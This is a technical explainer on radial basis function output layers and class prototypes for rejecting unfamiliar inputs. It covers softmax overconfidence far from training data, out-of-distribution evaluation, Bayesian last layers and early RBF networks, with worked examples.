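# Radial basis function output layers and learned class prototypes for rejecting unfamiliar inputs

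## Classifying by distance and rejecting what is far away

A distance-based classifier keeps one or more reference points for each class and assigns a new input to the class with the nearest reference point. It can also reject an input that is far from every reference point, since such an input probably belongs to none of the classes. Most neural network classifiers instead return one of their training classes for every input, so a network trained only on cats and dogs will label a photograph of a fox as a cat or a dog.

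The idea goes back to the radial basis function networks of the late 1980s. Researchers soon abandoned it in deep networks because it was hard to train. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) brought it back as deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ).

Refusing to classify an input is useful when someone or something else can take over. Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2018), in *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification*, give the example of a driver-assistance system that switches itself off when it is too uncertain and returns responsibility to the driver. In health care, an uncertain classification can prompt further tests or an expert's opinion. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, add that this still saves labour, because people step in only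 for a small number of cases. But a classifier that refuses every input makes no mistakes and is useless, so every method has to trade accuracy on the inputs it answers against the share of inputs it answers.

### Softmax heads and distance heads

A deep classifier has two parts, a feature extractor and a head. The feature extractor, which holds nearly all the layers, turns an input into a vector of numbers called its features. The head turns the features into one score per class. In ResNet-18, a common image network, the feature extractor reduces a photograph to 512 numbers, and a head for ten classes turns those into ten scores.

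The usual head is linear. For each class c it multiplies the features z by a set of weights and adds a constant, s_c = w_c · z + b_c. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

Softmax converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the probabilities always sum to 1, the least committed output possible with three classes is a third each, and no output means "none of these". Van Amersfoort and colleagues observe that a softmax network could learn to give that even split to unfamiliar inputs only by training on extra data of that kind, and only if what it learned carried over to other unfamiliar inputs. They report that in practice it does not. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) makes the narrower claim that a softmax layer in isolation can learn intermediate probabilities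 where classes overlap, but does not lower its confidence far from the training data.

A distance head stores a point for each class instead of a set of weights. The point is called a centroid if it is the average of the class's features, or a prototype if training moves it directly. A class may have several prototypes. Fischer and colleagues define a prototype-based classifier by a winner-takes-all rule, which gives each input the label of the closest prototype.

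That rule yields a class but no measure of confidence. For this DUQ uses a Gaussian radial basis function, a radial basis function being any function whose value depends only on the distance between its input and a centre. In its simplest form, with e_c for the centroid of class c, the kernel value is

K_c(z) = exp(−‖z − e_c‖² / 2σ²)

The kernel value equals 1 at the centroid and falls toward 0 with distance. The length scale σ sets how quickly it falls: the value is 0.61 at a distance of σ, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ. The predicted class is the one with the highest kernel value, which is also the certainty score. Kernel values need not sum to 1, so all of them can be close to 0 at once. For the same reason, they are not probabilities, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

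### Three inputs and three centroids

Suppose the features have two dimensions, σ is 1, and the centroids of classes A, B and C are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The table gives the kernel values for three inputs, and its last column gives the highest probability that a matching softmax head would assign to any class.

| Input | Features | K for A | K for B | K for C | Largest softmax share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
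| Familiar | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.78 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.995 (A) |
| Between A and B | (2, 0) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00005 | 0.50 (A and B tie) |
| Far from all | (8, 3) | below 0.000001 | 0.000004 | below 0.000001 | 1.00 (B) |

The softmax column uses the same centroids, with −‖z − e_c‖²/2σ² as the score for each class. Expanding the square gives a ‖z‖² term that is identical for every class, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves a score that is linear in z. A linear softmax head with weights e_c/σ² and suitable constants therefore computes exactly the kernel values divided by their sum. This division preserves the relative sizes of the kernel values but removes the information about how far the input is from all the centroids, which is why the far input gets a higher softmax confidence than the familiar one.

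The kernel head can reject any input whose highest kernel value is below a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 accepts only inputs within 1.18 of a centroid, so it accepts the familiar input and rejects the other two. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 extends that distance to 2.15 and also accepts the in-between input. Doubling the length scale σ would have raised that input's kernel value from 0.14 to 0.61, so a threshold can't be interpreted without knowing σ.

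Chow showed by 1970 that, when the true class probabilities are known, the best rule is to reject an input if its highest class probability falls below a fixed threshold. The threshold depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection. If an error is ten times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. Fischer and colleagues object that real classifiers seldom provide trustworthy probabilities, and that the relative harm of errors and rejections may be unknown or may change. A threshold on kernel values has to be set from data.

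### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

The model should reject both the second and third inputs in the table, but for different reasons. Hendrickx and colleagues call rejecting the second input ambiguity rejection, because the model cannot recover the right label in that region, and rejecting the third novelty rejection, because the input is too unlike anything in the training set. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) attributes ambiguity to overlapping classes and mislabeled training data, and novelty to rare inputs and changes in the data between training and use.

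The two cases correspond roughly to a standard division of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and collecting more of the same data does not remove it. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler, where each reading differs a little and taking more readings does not make the next one less noisy. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. His example is a classifier trained on one hundred dogs and a single cat, which fails on many cats until it is trained on more of them.

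The correspondence is loose. Hendrickx and colleagues count the errors a linear classifier makes on classes with a curved boundary as ambiguity, though a more flexible model would remove them. They also note that classes may overlap only because an informative feature is missing. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, go further and call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either depending on the chosen model and features. For a distance head, the useful distinction is whether an input lies near several classes or near none.

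The highest kernel value does not capture that distinction. Take a fourth input at (−2, 0), on the side of A away from B. Its highest kernel value is 0.14, the same as for the input halfway between A and B, although nothing about it suggests B. The second-highest kernel value separates the two inputs here (practically zero for the fourth input, 0.14 for the halfway one), but this difference shrinks as the classes move apart. If A and B were eight units apart instead of four, the halfway point would have a kernel value of 0.0003 for each and would look far from every class. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) make this objection to DUQ in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. van Amersfoort and colleagues had conceded that they had no formal way to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. They partly address the problem by arguing that training can place the centroids of overlapping classes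 close together, so that an ambiguous input lands near both, and they show this on a toy problem with two overlapping Gaussian clouds.

Softmax has the opposite weakness, and Mukhoti and colleagues built a dataset to expose it. Dirty-MNIST mixes ordinary handwritten digits with digits that could plausibly carry more than one label. They trained networks on it and then tested them on images of clothing from another dataset, Fashion-MNIST. The entropy of the softmax output, which is high when probability is spread evenly across the classes, separated clear digits from ambiguous ones. For clothing it took arbitrary values, so it could not separate clothing from digits. A second score, the density of training features around the input, separated clothing from digits but mixed clear digits with ambiguous ones. It separated clothing from digits only in a network they had constrained to preserve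 distances. In two older designs without the constraint, the densities of clothing and digits overlapped. This overlap is a symptom of feature collapse, in which the feature extractor maps unfamiliar inputs to the same place as familiar ones, so no head that works on distance can tell them apart.

Conformal prediction can separate two reasons for rejecting an input, ambiguity and novelty. For each candidate label, it computes a p-value, the fraction of examples at least as strange as the new input would be under that label, and keeps the label if the p-value is above a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.05 and there are two labels. With p-values of 0.40 and 0.01, only the first label remains, and it becomes the answer. With 0.40 and 0.30, both remain, which Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat as an ambiguity rejection. With 0.02 and 0.01, neither remains, which they treat as a novelty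 rejection. The distinction matters because a doctor may settle an ambiguous case with a different test, whereas an unfamiliar case may be worth labelling and adding to the training set.

### Measuring how well a classifier rejects

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date the term to 2017 and describe several related fields that developed separately, including novelty detection and open-set recognition. A detector needs only a score and a threshold. Suppose four familiar inputs have certainty scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and three unfamiliar ones have 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 correctly rejects two of the three unfamiliar inputs and wrongly rejects one familiar input.

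The counts depend on the threshold, so most papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Hendrycks and Gimpel describe it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) as the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Their paper also proposed the largest softmax probability as the baseline score for this task. The seven inputs above form twelve pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input. The familiar input scores higher in ten of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 means perfect separation.

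AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so ranking inputs by distance to the nearest centroid or by highest kernel value gives the same result, and changing a shared length scale after training does not affect it. AUROC also does not reflect how common unfamiliar inputs are, a caveat that Hendrycks and Gimpel raise. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, a threshold that refuses 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones produces about 53 needless refusals for every justified one.

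AUROC depends heavily on the choice of unfamiliar data. Benchmarks label this data near or far by how closely it resembles the training set. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Valdenegro-Toro lists the similar photographs of CIFAR-100 as near and handwritten digits as far. The near set is much harder to distinguish from CIFAR-10.

Open-set recognition also requires the classifier to name the known classes correctly. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes a set-up in which the classifier trains on K of a dataset's N classes and is tested on all N. For example, it might train on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and be tested on 0 to 9. Suppose the test contains 100 images of known digits and 100 of unknown ones. At some threshold, the classifier accepts 90 of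 the known images, labels 85 of those correctly, and mistakenly accepts 5 unknown images. Its correct classification rate is then 85% at a false positive rate of 5%. AUROC would ignore the labelling errors on the other five known images it accepted.

Papers disagree about how to choose that threshold. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) chooses it on validation data and reports the resulting accuracy over known and unknown samples together, which in the example would be 180 out of 200, or 90%. *SmoothOperator* (2026) does not use that measure because choosing the threshold requires a stand-in set of unknown samples, often from a different dataset. It instead reports the correct classification rate at a 5% false positive rate. Measuring a false positive rate also requires unknown samples, so with either method, anyone who deploys such a classifier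 has to guess what the unknown inputs will look like.

The usual tool for ambiguity is the accuracy-reject curve, which plots accuracy on the accepted inputs against either the share of inputs the classifier accepts or the share it refuses. Suppose ten test inputs are ranked from least to most certain, and the classifier gets the first, second and fourth wrong. With no refusals, its accuracy is 70%. Refusing the two least certain inputs raises it to 7 out of 8, or 87.5%. Refusing four raises it to 100%, but also discards one correct answer and leaves only 60% of inputs answered. The curve does not always reach 100%. In an illustration by Fischer and colleagues with thirteen points, the classifier is wrong on the point it is most certain about, so a threshold can remove that error only by refusing every point.

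Ordinary test sets contain only known classes, so a good accuracy-reject curve on one is no evidence that a classifier will reject inputs from unfamiliar classes. Hendrickx and colleagues stress that the test set must include examples of the kind of input the classifier is supposed to reject.

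## Confidence far from the training data under softmax and radial basis outputs

In the earlier example with three centroids, the input farthest from all of them got the highest softmax confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, which are very common, also give high softmax confidence far from the data in almost every direction. They also proved that a radial basis function network assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from its centres.

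### Why a ReLU network grows more certain with distance

A network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) is piecewise affine, meaning that its input space splits into finitely many regions and the network is affine (linear plus a constant) inside each. A ReLU outputs max(0, t) for an input t, so it is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. When the set of units that are on is fixed, each layer only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, and these steps combine into one. The class scores are then f(x) = Vx + a, with one row of V for each class, and V and a change only where some unit switches on or off. The number of regions is finite because a network with N hidden units has at most 2^N on-off patterns. Convolutions, residual connections, max pooling and average pooling all keep the network piecewise affine.

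Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 2), and that it scores class A as h₁ − 2h₂ and class B as 0 everywhere. A's score is 0 for negative x, rises to 2 at x = 2, and then falls as 4 − x. Softmax confidence in A peaks at 0.88. B overtakes A at x = 4, and confidence in B reaches 0.998 at x = 10 and 0.9999999 at x = 20, whether or not the training set contained any inputs beyond x = 3.

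The general proof follows a ray. Start from an input x and multiply it by a growing number t, which moves it away from the origin in a straight line. Each region is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex, so a straight line that leaves a region cannot come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that region the score of class k is t(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the class's row of V. If k is the class with the largest v_k · x, its softmax probability is

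p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ_{l≠k} exp(t(v_l − v_k) · x + a_l − a_k))

Each (v_l − v_k) · x is negative, so the sum shrinks to 0 as t grows and p_k tends to 1. This is Theorem 3.1 of Hein and colleagues.

The theorem requires that V has no two identical rows in any region. If the two leading classes had the same row, the gap between their scores would stop growing and neither probability would reach 1. Two different rows can still tie for a particular x, but only in directions that together have zero volume, so the result holds for "almost any" input rather than all inputs. The small network above breaks the condition for negative x, where both hidden units are off, both rows are zero, and the confidence stays at 0.5 however far x moves. Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine a normally trained network having identical rows in every region that stretches to infinity, and they knew of no way to force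 this.

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, does not prevent high confidence far from the training data, because it only divides all scores by a constant. Dividing by 10 cuts B's lead at x = 10 from 6 to 0.6, but by x = 64 the lead is back to 6. A reject option based on the largest softmax probability also fails, because that probability is still high far from the training data.

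Other measures of uncertainty also stop changing far from the training data. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) show in *Know Your Limits* that, if V has no zero entries, the whole softmax output stops changing as a single input feature is pushed outward, so its entropy settles at a fixed level. They extend the argument to ensembles, which average several networks, and to variational methods, which average over sampled weights. Once every member's prediction has stopped changing, so have the variance between members and the mutual information, a measure of how much the members disagree. The fixed level can still indicate high uncertainty if the members settle on different classes, but it no longer depends on how far out the input is.

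### The bound for a radial basis function network

The second theorem concerns a network whose score for class k is a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels centred on the N training points x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−‖x − x_l‖² / 2σ²)

A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Let K without a subscript be the number of classes, r the distance from x to the nearest centre, and A the largest value of Σ_l |α_jl − α_kl| over all pairs of classes j and k, which measures how far apart two classes' weights can be. Theorem 3.2 guarantees that every class probability lies within ε of 1/K whenever

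r² ≥ 2σ² ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

The proof uses the fact that no kernel exceeds exp(−r²/2σ²) at distance r or more, so no two scores differ by more than A exp(−r²/2σ²). The condition on r makes that difference at most ln(1 + Kε). The exponentials of any two scores then differ by a factor of at most 1 + Kε, so no probability exceeds (1 + Kε)/K, which is 1/K + ε. The lower limit follows in the same way.

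Suppose there are ten classes, σ is 1, A is 100 and ε is 0.01. Then ln(1.1) is 0.0953, A divided by that is 1,049, and the logarithm of the result is 6.96. Twice that is 13.9, and its square root is 3.73, so r must be at least 3.73. Beyond that distance from every centre, all ten probabilities lie between 0.09 and 0.11. The required distance depends far more on the length scale σ than on the weights. Making the weights a hundred times larger increases the distance only to 4.81, because A enters through a logarithm, whereas doubling σ increases it to 7.46.

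Hein and colleagues write that this behaviour was already known qualitatively, but that they could find no earlier statement of it. The distances in their theorem are between raw inputs. They describe getting a similar result for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

### Three output rules with different limits

"Distance-based" can describe at least three ways of computing an output, which give different results for inputs far from the centroids. Suppose the centroids are at −1 and +1, and σ is 1. An input at 10 is then at distances of 11 and 9 from them, so its kernel values are 5.3 × 10⁻²⁷ and 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸.

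The network of Theorem 3.2 uses kernel values as scores and applies softmax to them. For an input at 10, both scores are practically zero, so each class gets 0.5. The weights on the kernel values matter nearer the centroids. Without them, an input at +1 has scores of 1 and 0.135, and its softmax confidence is only 0.70. With ten classes, the unweighted confidence could never exceed about 0.23, because at best one score is 1 and the other nine are 0. Multiplying each kernel value by 10 raises the confidence at +1 to 0.9998 and leaves it at 0.5 for the input at 10.

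Another rule applies softmax directly to the negative squared distances. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, use it to classify images from a few examples per class, and each class's centroid is the average of its features. They also show that the rule is a linear classifier with weights 2e_k and constant −e_k · e_k, by the same cancellation as in the three-centroid example. If the squared distances are divided by 2σ², as in that example, the gap between the two scores here is exactly 2x. At x = 10, the gap is 20 and the confidence is 0.999999998. Theorem 3.1 applies in full to a ReLU network with this head, and so also to one that divides Gaussian kernel values by their sum.

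The cancellation occurs only when all classes share one length scale. Unequal length scales make the classifier nonlinear but don't reduce its confidence far from the centroids. If σ = 2 for the centroid at −1 and σ = 1 for the centroid at 1, the scores at x = 10 are −15.1 and −40.5. Softmax then assigns the input to the farther centroid with near certainty, because the class with the largest σ has the highest score far from all the centroids.

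The remaining rule uses the highest kernel value as the confidence without normalising it, as van Amersfoort and colleagues do in DUQ. For the distant input this value is 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is below any practical threshold, so the input is rejected.

| Certainty score | Input at 1 | Input at 0 | Input at 10 | Limit far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over kernel values times 10 | 0.9998 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 (1/K) |
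| Softmax over −distance²/2σ² | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.999999998 | 1 |
| Highest kernel value | 1.00 | 0.61 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0 |

The first and last rules both let a classifier reject the distant input. They differ at 0, halfway between the centroids, where the softmax over kernel values gives the same 0.50 as it does at 10. A uniform output can mean either that an input resembles every class equally or that it resembles none.

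### A kernel head on ReLU features

In a deep network the centroids sit in feature space, so Theorem 3.2 does not apply directly. The ray argument still gives an answer. DUQ multiplies the features f(x) by a learned matrix W_c for each class before measuring the distance to the centroid e_c. Along a ray the feature extractor eventually becomes affine, so f(tx) = tVx + a, where V and a now describe the features instead of the scores. The difference between the projected features and the centroid is then

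W_c f(tx) − e_c = t u_c + q_c, with u_c = W_c V x and q_c = W_c a − e_c

If u_c is not zero, the length of this vector grows in proportion to t. Once t‖u_c‖ exceeds ‖q_c‖, the kernel value is at most exp(−(t‖u_c‖ − ‖q_c‖)²/2σ²), so it falls rapidly to 0 as t increases. If u_c is zero, the projected features no longer change with t, and the kernel value stays at exp(−‖q_c‖²/2σ²), which can be anything up to 1. A single class with u_c = 0 is enough to keep the highest kernel value from vanishing.

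Both outcomes occur in the two-unit network. Suppose the features are (h₁, h₂), with no projection, and the centroids are the features of x = 1 and x = 6, which are (1, 0) and (6, 4). An input at 10 has features (10, 8) and a highest kernel value of 10⁻⁷, which keeps falling as x increases. Every negative input, whether −1 or −1,000,000, has features (0, 0). These are at distance 1 from the first centroid, which gives a kernel value of 0.61, so a threshold of 0.5 accepts all negative inputs.

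As with identical rows, this requires either a region where W_c V is zero or a direction from a set with no volume. A trained network with hundreds of features may have no such region, but the form of the head does not rule one out.

Layer normalisation affects confidence far from the training data for both softmax and kernel heads. It rescales the values in a layer to a fixed mean and spread, separately for each input. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that the scores computed after such a layer cannot grow without limit, so softmax confidence cannot tend to 1. Batch normalisation does not limit the scores in this way, because it relies on statistics of the training data. Even limited scores can produce very high confidence. With two classes, a gap of 20 between the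 scores gives a confidence of 0.999999998. Layer normalisation is a drawback for a kernel head because it keeps the features of a distant input within a fixed distance of every centroid. The kernel values therefore cannot fall to 0, and the features may even land close to a centroid.

Training affects how tight the limit is. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) study infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence on a regression task. With at least one layer normalisation, the network's expected output has a finite bound that holds at any distance from the data. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit as that distance increases. In their experiments, small networks with two layers of 128 units continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line unless they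 contained a layer normalisation. They also prove that no single bound covers every set of weights that minimises the training loss, so the guarantee depends on which of those weights gradient descent reaches.

### What this means for images

The theorems concern inputs that can move arbitrarily far away, which images cannot do because their pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying an image by a growing number soon takes it outside this range, so the ray may leave the permitted range long before it reaches its last region. Two colour images of 32 by 32 pixels have 3,072 values each and can be at most √3,072, or about 55.4, apart. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 3.1 does not directly apply to images. It applies more directly to data such as laboratory measurements, where a faulty sensor or a different unit can produce a value far outside the training range.

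The favourable result for kernel heads is just as limited. A picture of a house number is unfamiliar to a classifier of animals and vehicles because of what it shows, but it may be close to the training images in pixel space. A kernel head rejects it only if the feature extractor puts it far from the centroids, and feature collapse can prevent that.

Hein and colleagues also ran experiments in which they scaled images of uniform random noise and looked for the smallest multiplier that made an ordinary network 99.9% confident. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100, and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They then moved the scaled noise back into the permitted pixel range, and for each dataset at least 98.7% of the resulting images still got a confidence above 95%. The theorem's construction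 can thus produce overconfident predictions on valid images, though only on noise deliberately altered in this way.

They also tested a training remedy, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET). Half of each training batch consists of blurred noise. For each noise image, the method searches nearby images for the one on which the network is most confident and penalises that confidence. The table gives their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. "Adversarial noise" means noise altered in the same way at test time.

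| Test images | Ordinary training: mean confidence | AUROC | ACET: mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | – | 0.948 | – |
| SVHN | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.263 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.764 | 0.852 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.827 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.035 | 0.112 | 0.999 |

The ordinary network is less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, and its AUROC of about 0.85 is well above chance. Softmax confidence is therefore a mediocre detector of unfamiliar real images, but more useful than Theorem 3.1 alone would suggest. ACET helped greatly on noise and house numbers but not at all on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training set. The theorem also still applies to networks trained with ACET. The one trained on CIFAR-10 reached 99.9% confidence on scaled noise at a median multiplier of 45.3, compared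 with 8.1 without ACET.

### Bayesian last layers

A kernel head is not the only way to lower confidence far from the data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, keep the ordinary linear head but replace its single set of weights with a Gaussian distribution, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and average the predictions over it. For two classes, the averaged probability is approximately the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−z) of

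z = μ · φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

where φ stands for the features. The numerator is the usual score. The denominator grows with the spread of scores that the different weights would give. Along a ray both grow in proportion to t, so z levels off instead of growing for ever. Its size in the limit is at most ‖μ‖/√(πλ/8), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance of the weights in the direction where they are best determined.

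The result guarantees a confidence below 1 but not necessarily a low one, so its usefulness depends on λ. If ‖μ‖ is 2, the limit on confidence is 0.69 for λ = 16, 0.96 for λ = 1, and indistinguishable from 1 for λ = 0.01.

The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the weights of an already trained network and takes its covariance from the curvature of the loss there. It needs no retraining and, for two classes, leaves the decision boundary unchanged. The proof covers only two classes, but the experiments included more, using noise multiplied by 2,000. For CIFAR-10, mean confidence on the noise fell from 0.987 to 0.174 and the AUROC rose from 0.109 to 1.000. For MNIST, confidence only fell from 1.000 to 0.999, with an AUROC of 0.096. A more thorough approximation covering every layer reached an AUROC of 0.973 on MNIST, but it took 151 seconds to classify the CIFAR-10 test set, compared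 with 1.7 seconds for the last-layer version.

The same researchers explain the shortfall in Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. The variance of the score grows with the square of t, so its standard deviation grows only as fast as the score itself. They add a random function with mean zero whose variance is negligible near the training data and grows with the cube of t. The ratio z of the score to its standard deviation then shrinks as 1/√t, and every class probability tends to 1/K for any number of classes. The proof relies on similar approximations to the earlier one. The added function also improved the rejection of ordinary unfamiliar images. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 24.8% to 3.6% for MNIST, but only from 69.5% to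 63.0% for CIFAR-100.

### Adding an alternative that wins far away

The example with unequal length scales suggests another remedy. The widest kernel always has the largest value far away, so it should belong to no known class. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) does this with two mixtures of Gaussians over the inputs, one fitted to the training data and a wider one fitted to a large collection of other images. The model averages the network's softmax output, weighted by the first density, with a uniform output, weighted by the second. In the one-dimensional example, each centroid can have a Gaussian of width 1, with a background Gaussian of width 3 centred at 0 and equal weight for the two densities. The confidence at x = 10 then drops from 0.999999998 to 0.5, but the confidence at x = 1 also drops, from 0.88 to 0.74.

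They prove that if every background Gaussian is wider than every training Gaussian, the confidence tends to 1/K far from the training data. They also give an explicit distance beyond which it is within any chosen margin of 1/K. Their model can also certify a whole neighbourhood of an input. When they searched certified neighbourhoods of noise images for confident predictions, every other detector they tested failed on at least one dataset. But the guarantee depends on distances between images, and they note that Euclidean distance is a poor measure for this, so they rescale it using the covariance of the training images.

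An extra "none of these" class is simpler, but an ordinary one guarantees nothing. Its score is linear in the features like all the others, so along some rays a known class has the steepest slope and wins. Rashid and colleagues change the extra score to

s_extra = w · f(x)² + b

where f(x)² squares each feature separately and all the weights in w are positive. Along a ray the features grow in proportion to t, so this score grows with t² and overtakes every linear one. They prove that no known class's confidence can tend to 1 with any feature extractor, and that for ReLU networks the extra class wins along almost every ray, again with a condition on identical rows. The method, PreLoad, trains the extra class on 300,000 auxiliary images.

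With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, PreLoad accepted none of the noise multiplied by 10,000 for any of five training sets, while standard networks accepted at least 99.4% of it. Networks with an ordinary extra class, trained on the same auxiliary images as PreLoad, varied widely between runs and accepted an average of 20% of the noise for CIFAR-10. On more realistic unfamiliar images, also for CIFAR-10, PreLoad accepted 6.0% and the ordinary extra class 5.7%, compared with 51.1% for a standard network. Most of this improvement must come from the auxiliary images, since both methods use them and only PreLoad uses squared features.

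The same comparison includes the feature-density score of Mukhoti and colleagues, which fits Gaussians to the features and so depends on distance much as a kernel head does. It also accepted none of the scaled noise, but without auxiliary images to learn from, it accepted 38.0% of the realistic images for CIFAR-10 and 66.0% for CIFAR-100. A perfect result far from the data is therefore poor evidence of how well a detector handles unfamiliar photographs.

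## Early radial basis function networks and the output layer of LeNet-5

Broomhead and Lowe (1988), in *Multivariable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks*, designed the first radial basis function networks to fit functions to data. These networks had kernels in the hidden layer and a linear output, with no reference point for each class. LeNet-5, a 1998 convolutional network for reading characters, compared its last features with one stored point per class. DUQ later revived that arrangement.

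### Kernels in the hidden layer

In the 1980s, researchers usually trained neural networks by adjusting all the weights together with gradient descent, which is slow and can stop at a poor local minimum. Broomhead and Lowe wanted a network with a guaranteed solution, so they treated learning as interpolation, which means fitting a surface through known points. In *Radial Basis Function Networks*, Lowe (2015) traces the idea to a talk by the mathematician M. J. D. Powell that Broomhead attended.

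In the strict version, each of the m training inputs x_j is the centre of a basis function φ, and the output is

s(x) = Σ_j λ_j φ(‖x − x_j‖)

If the network's output at each training input x_i must equal the target f_i, the m weights λ satisfy m linear equations, Aλ = f, where A_ij = φ(‖x_i − x_j‖). Micchelli had proved that, for a large class of functions φ, the matrix A is invertible whenever the inputs are all different, so the equations have exactly one solution, which can be found with linear algebra.

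Exclusive-or is a small example of a function that no linear classifier can compute. The target is 1 for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1). With a Gaussian kernel centred on each corner and σ = 1, the kernel value is 0.607 between neighbouring corners and 0.368 between opposite corners. Solving the four equations gives weights of 3.42 for the corners with target 1 and −3.04 for the other two.

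An exact fit also reproduces any noise in the data, and inverting A becomes expensive when there are many training points. Broomhead and Lowe therefore used fewer centres than data points and added a constant to each output:

s_k(x) = λ_0k + Σ_j λ_jk φ(‖x − y_j‖)

where the y_j are now the centres. There are more equations than unknowns, so an exact solution seldom exists, but the pseudo-inverse of A gives the weights with the smallest squared error. For exclusive-or, two centres at (0, 0) and (1, 1) are enough, with a constant of 8.84 and a weight of −6.46 on each.

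A unit that computes a distance marks off a ball in input space, whereas an ordinary unit divides the space with a flat boundary. Broomhead and Lowe saw this as an advantage for classes that occupy several separate regions, which one hidden layer of kernels could handle. They did not propose it as a way to reject unfamiliar inputs, and the network's output does not identify them reliably. Far from all the centres, the four-kernel solution returns 0, the same value it returns for (0, 0), and the two-kernel solution returns 8.84. The bound that Hein and colleagues proved for distant inputs assumes Gaussian kernels and no constant terms. With constant terms, the softmax probabilities far from the centres approach values that depend on those terms and may be unequal.

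The kernels need not be local. Lowe says it is incorrect to assume they must be Gaussian, and warns that Gaussian kernels can have very poor numerical convergence in dense systems. With a kernel such as φ(r) = r, the output can grow without limit far from the data, as it can in a ReLU network.

### Two-stage training and moving centres

The least-squares solution requires the centres in advance. Broomhead and Lowe spread them evenly over the region containing the data or took a subset of the training inputs. Moody and Darken (1989) used k-means clustering instead, and this became the textbook method. K-means starts with k points, assigns each training input to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of the inputs assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The length scales then come from the spread of each cluster or the distances between neighbouring centres.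 With the centres and length scales fixed, linear regression on the kernel values gives the output weights.

The rule for choosing the length scale σ matters more for rejection than for fitting. Suppose the training inputs are 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10. K-means with two centres can place them at 1 and 9, and the root-mean-square distance within each cluster is 0.82. If σ is set to this distance, an input at 5 has a kernel value of 0.000006 for both centres, so a threshold would reject it. Setting σ to half the distance between the centres, which is 4, raises the value to 0.61. The wider kernels give a smoother fit across the gap, but they make it harder to detect that the gap contains no data.

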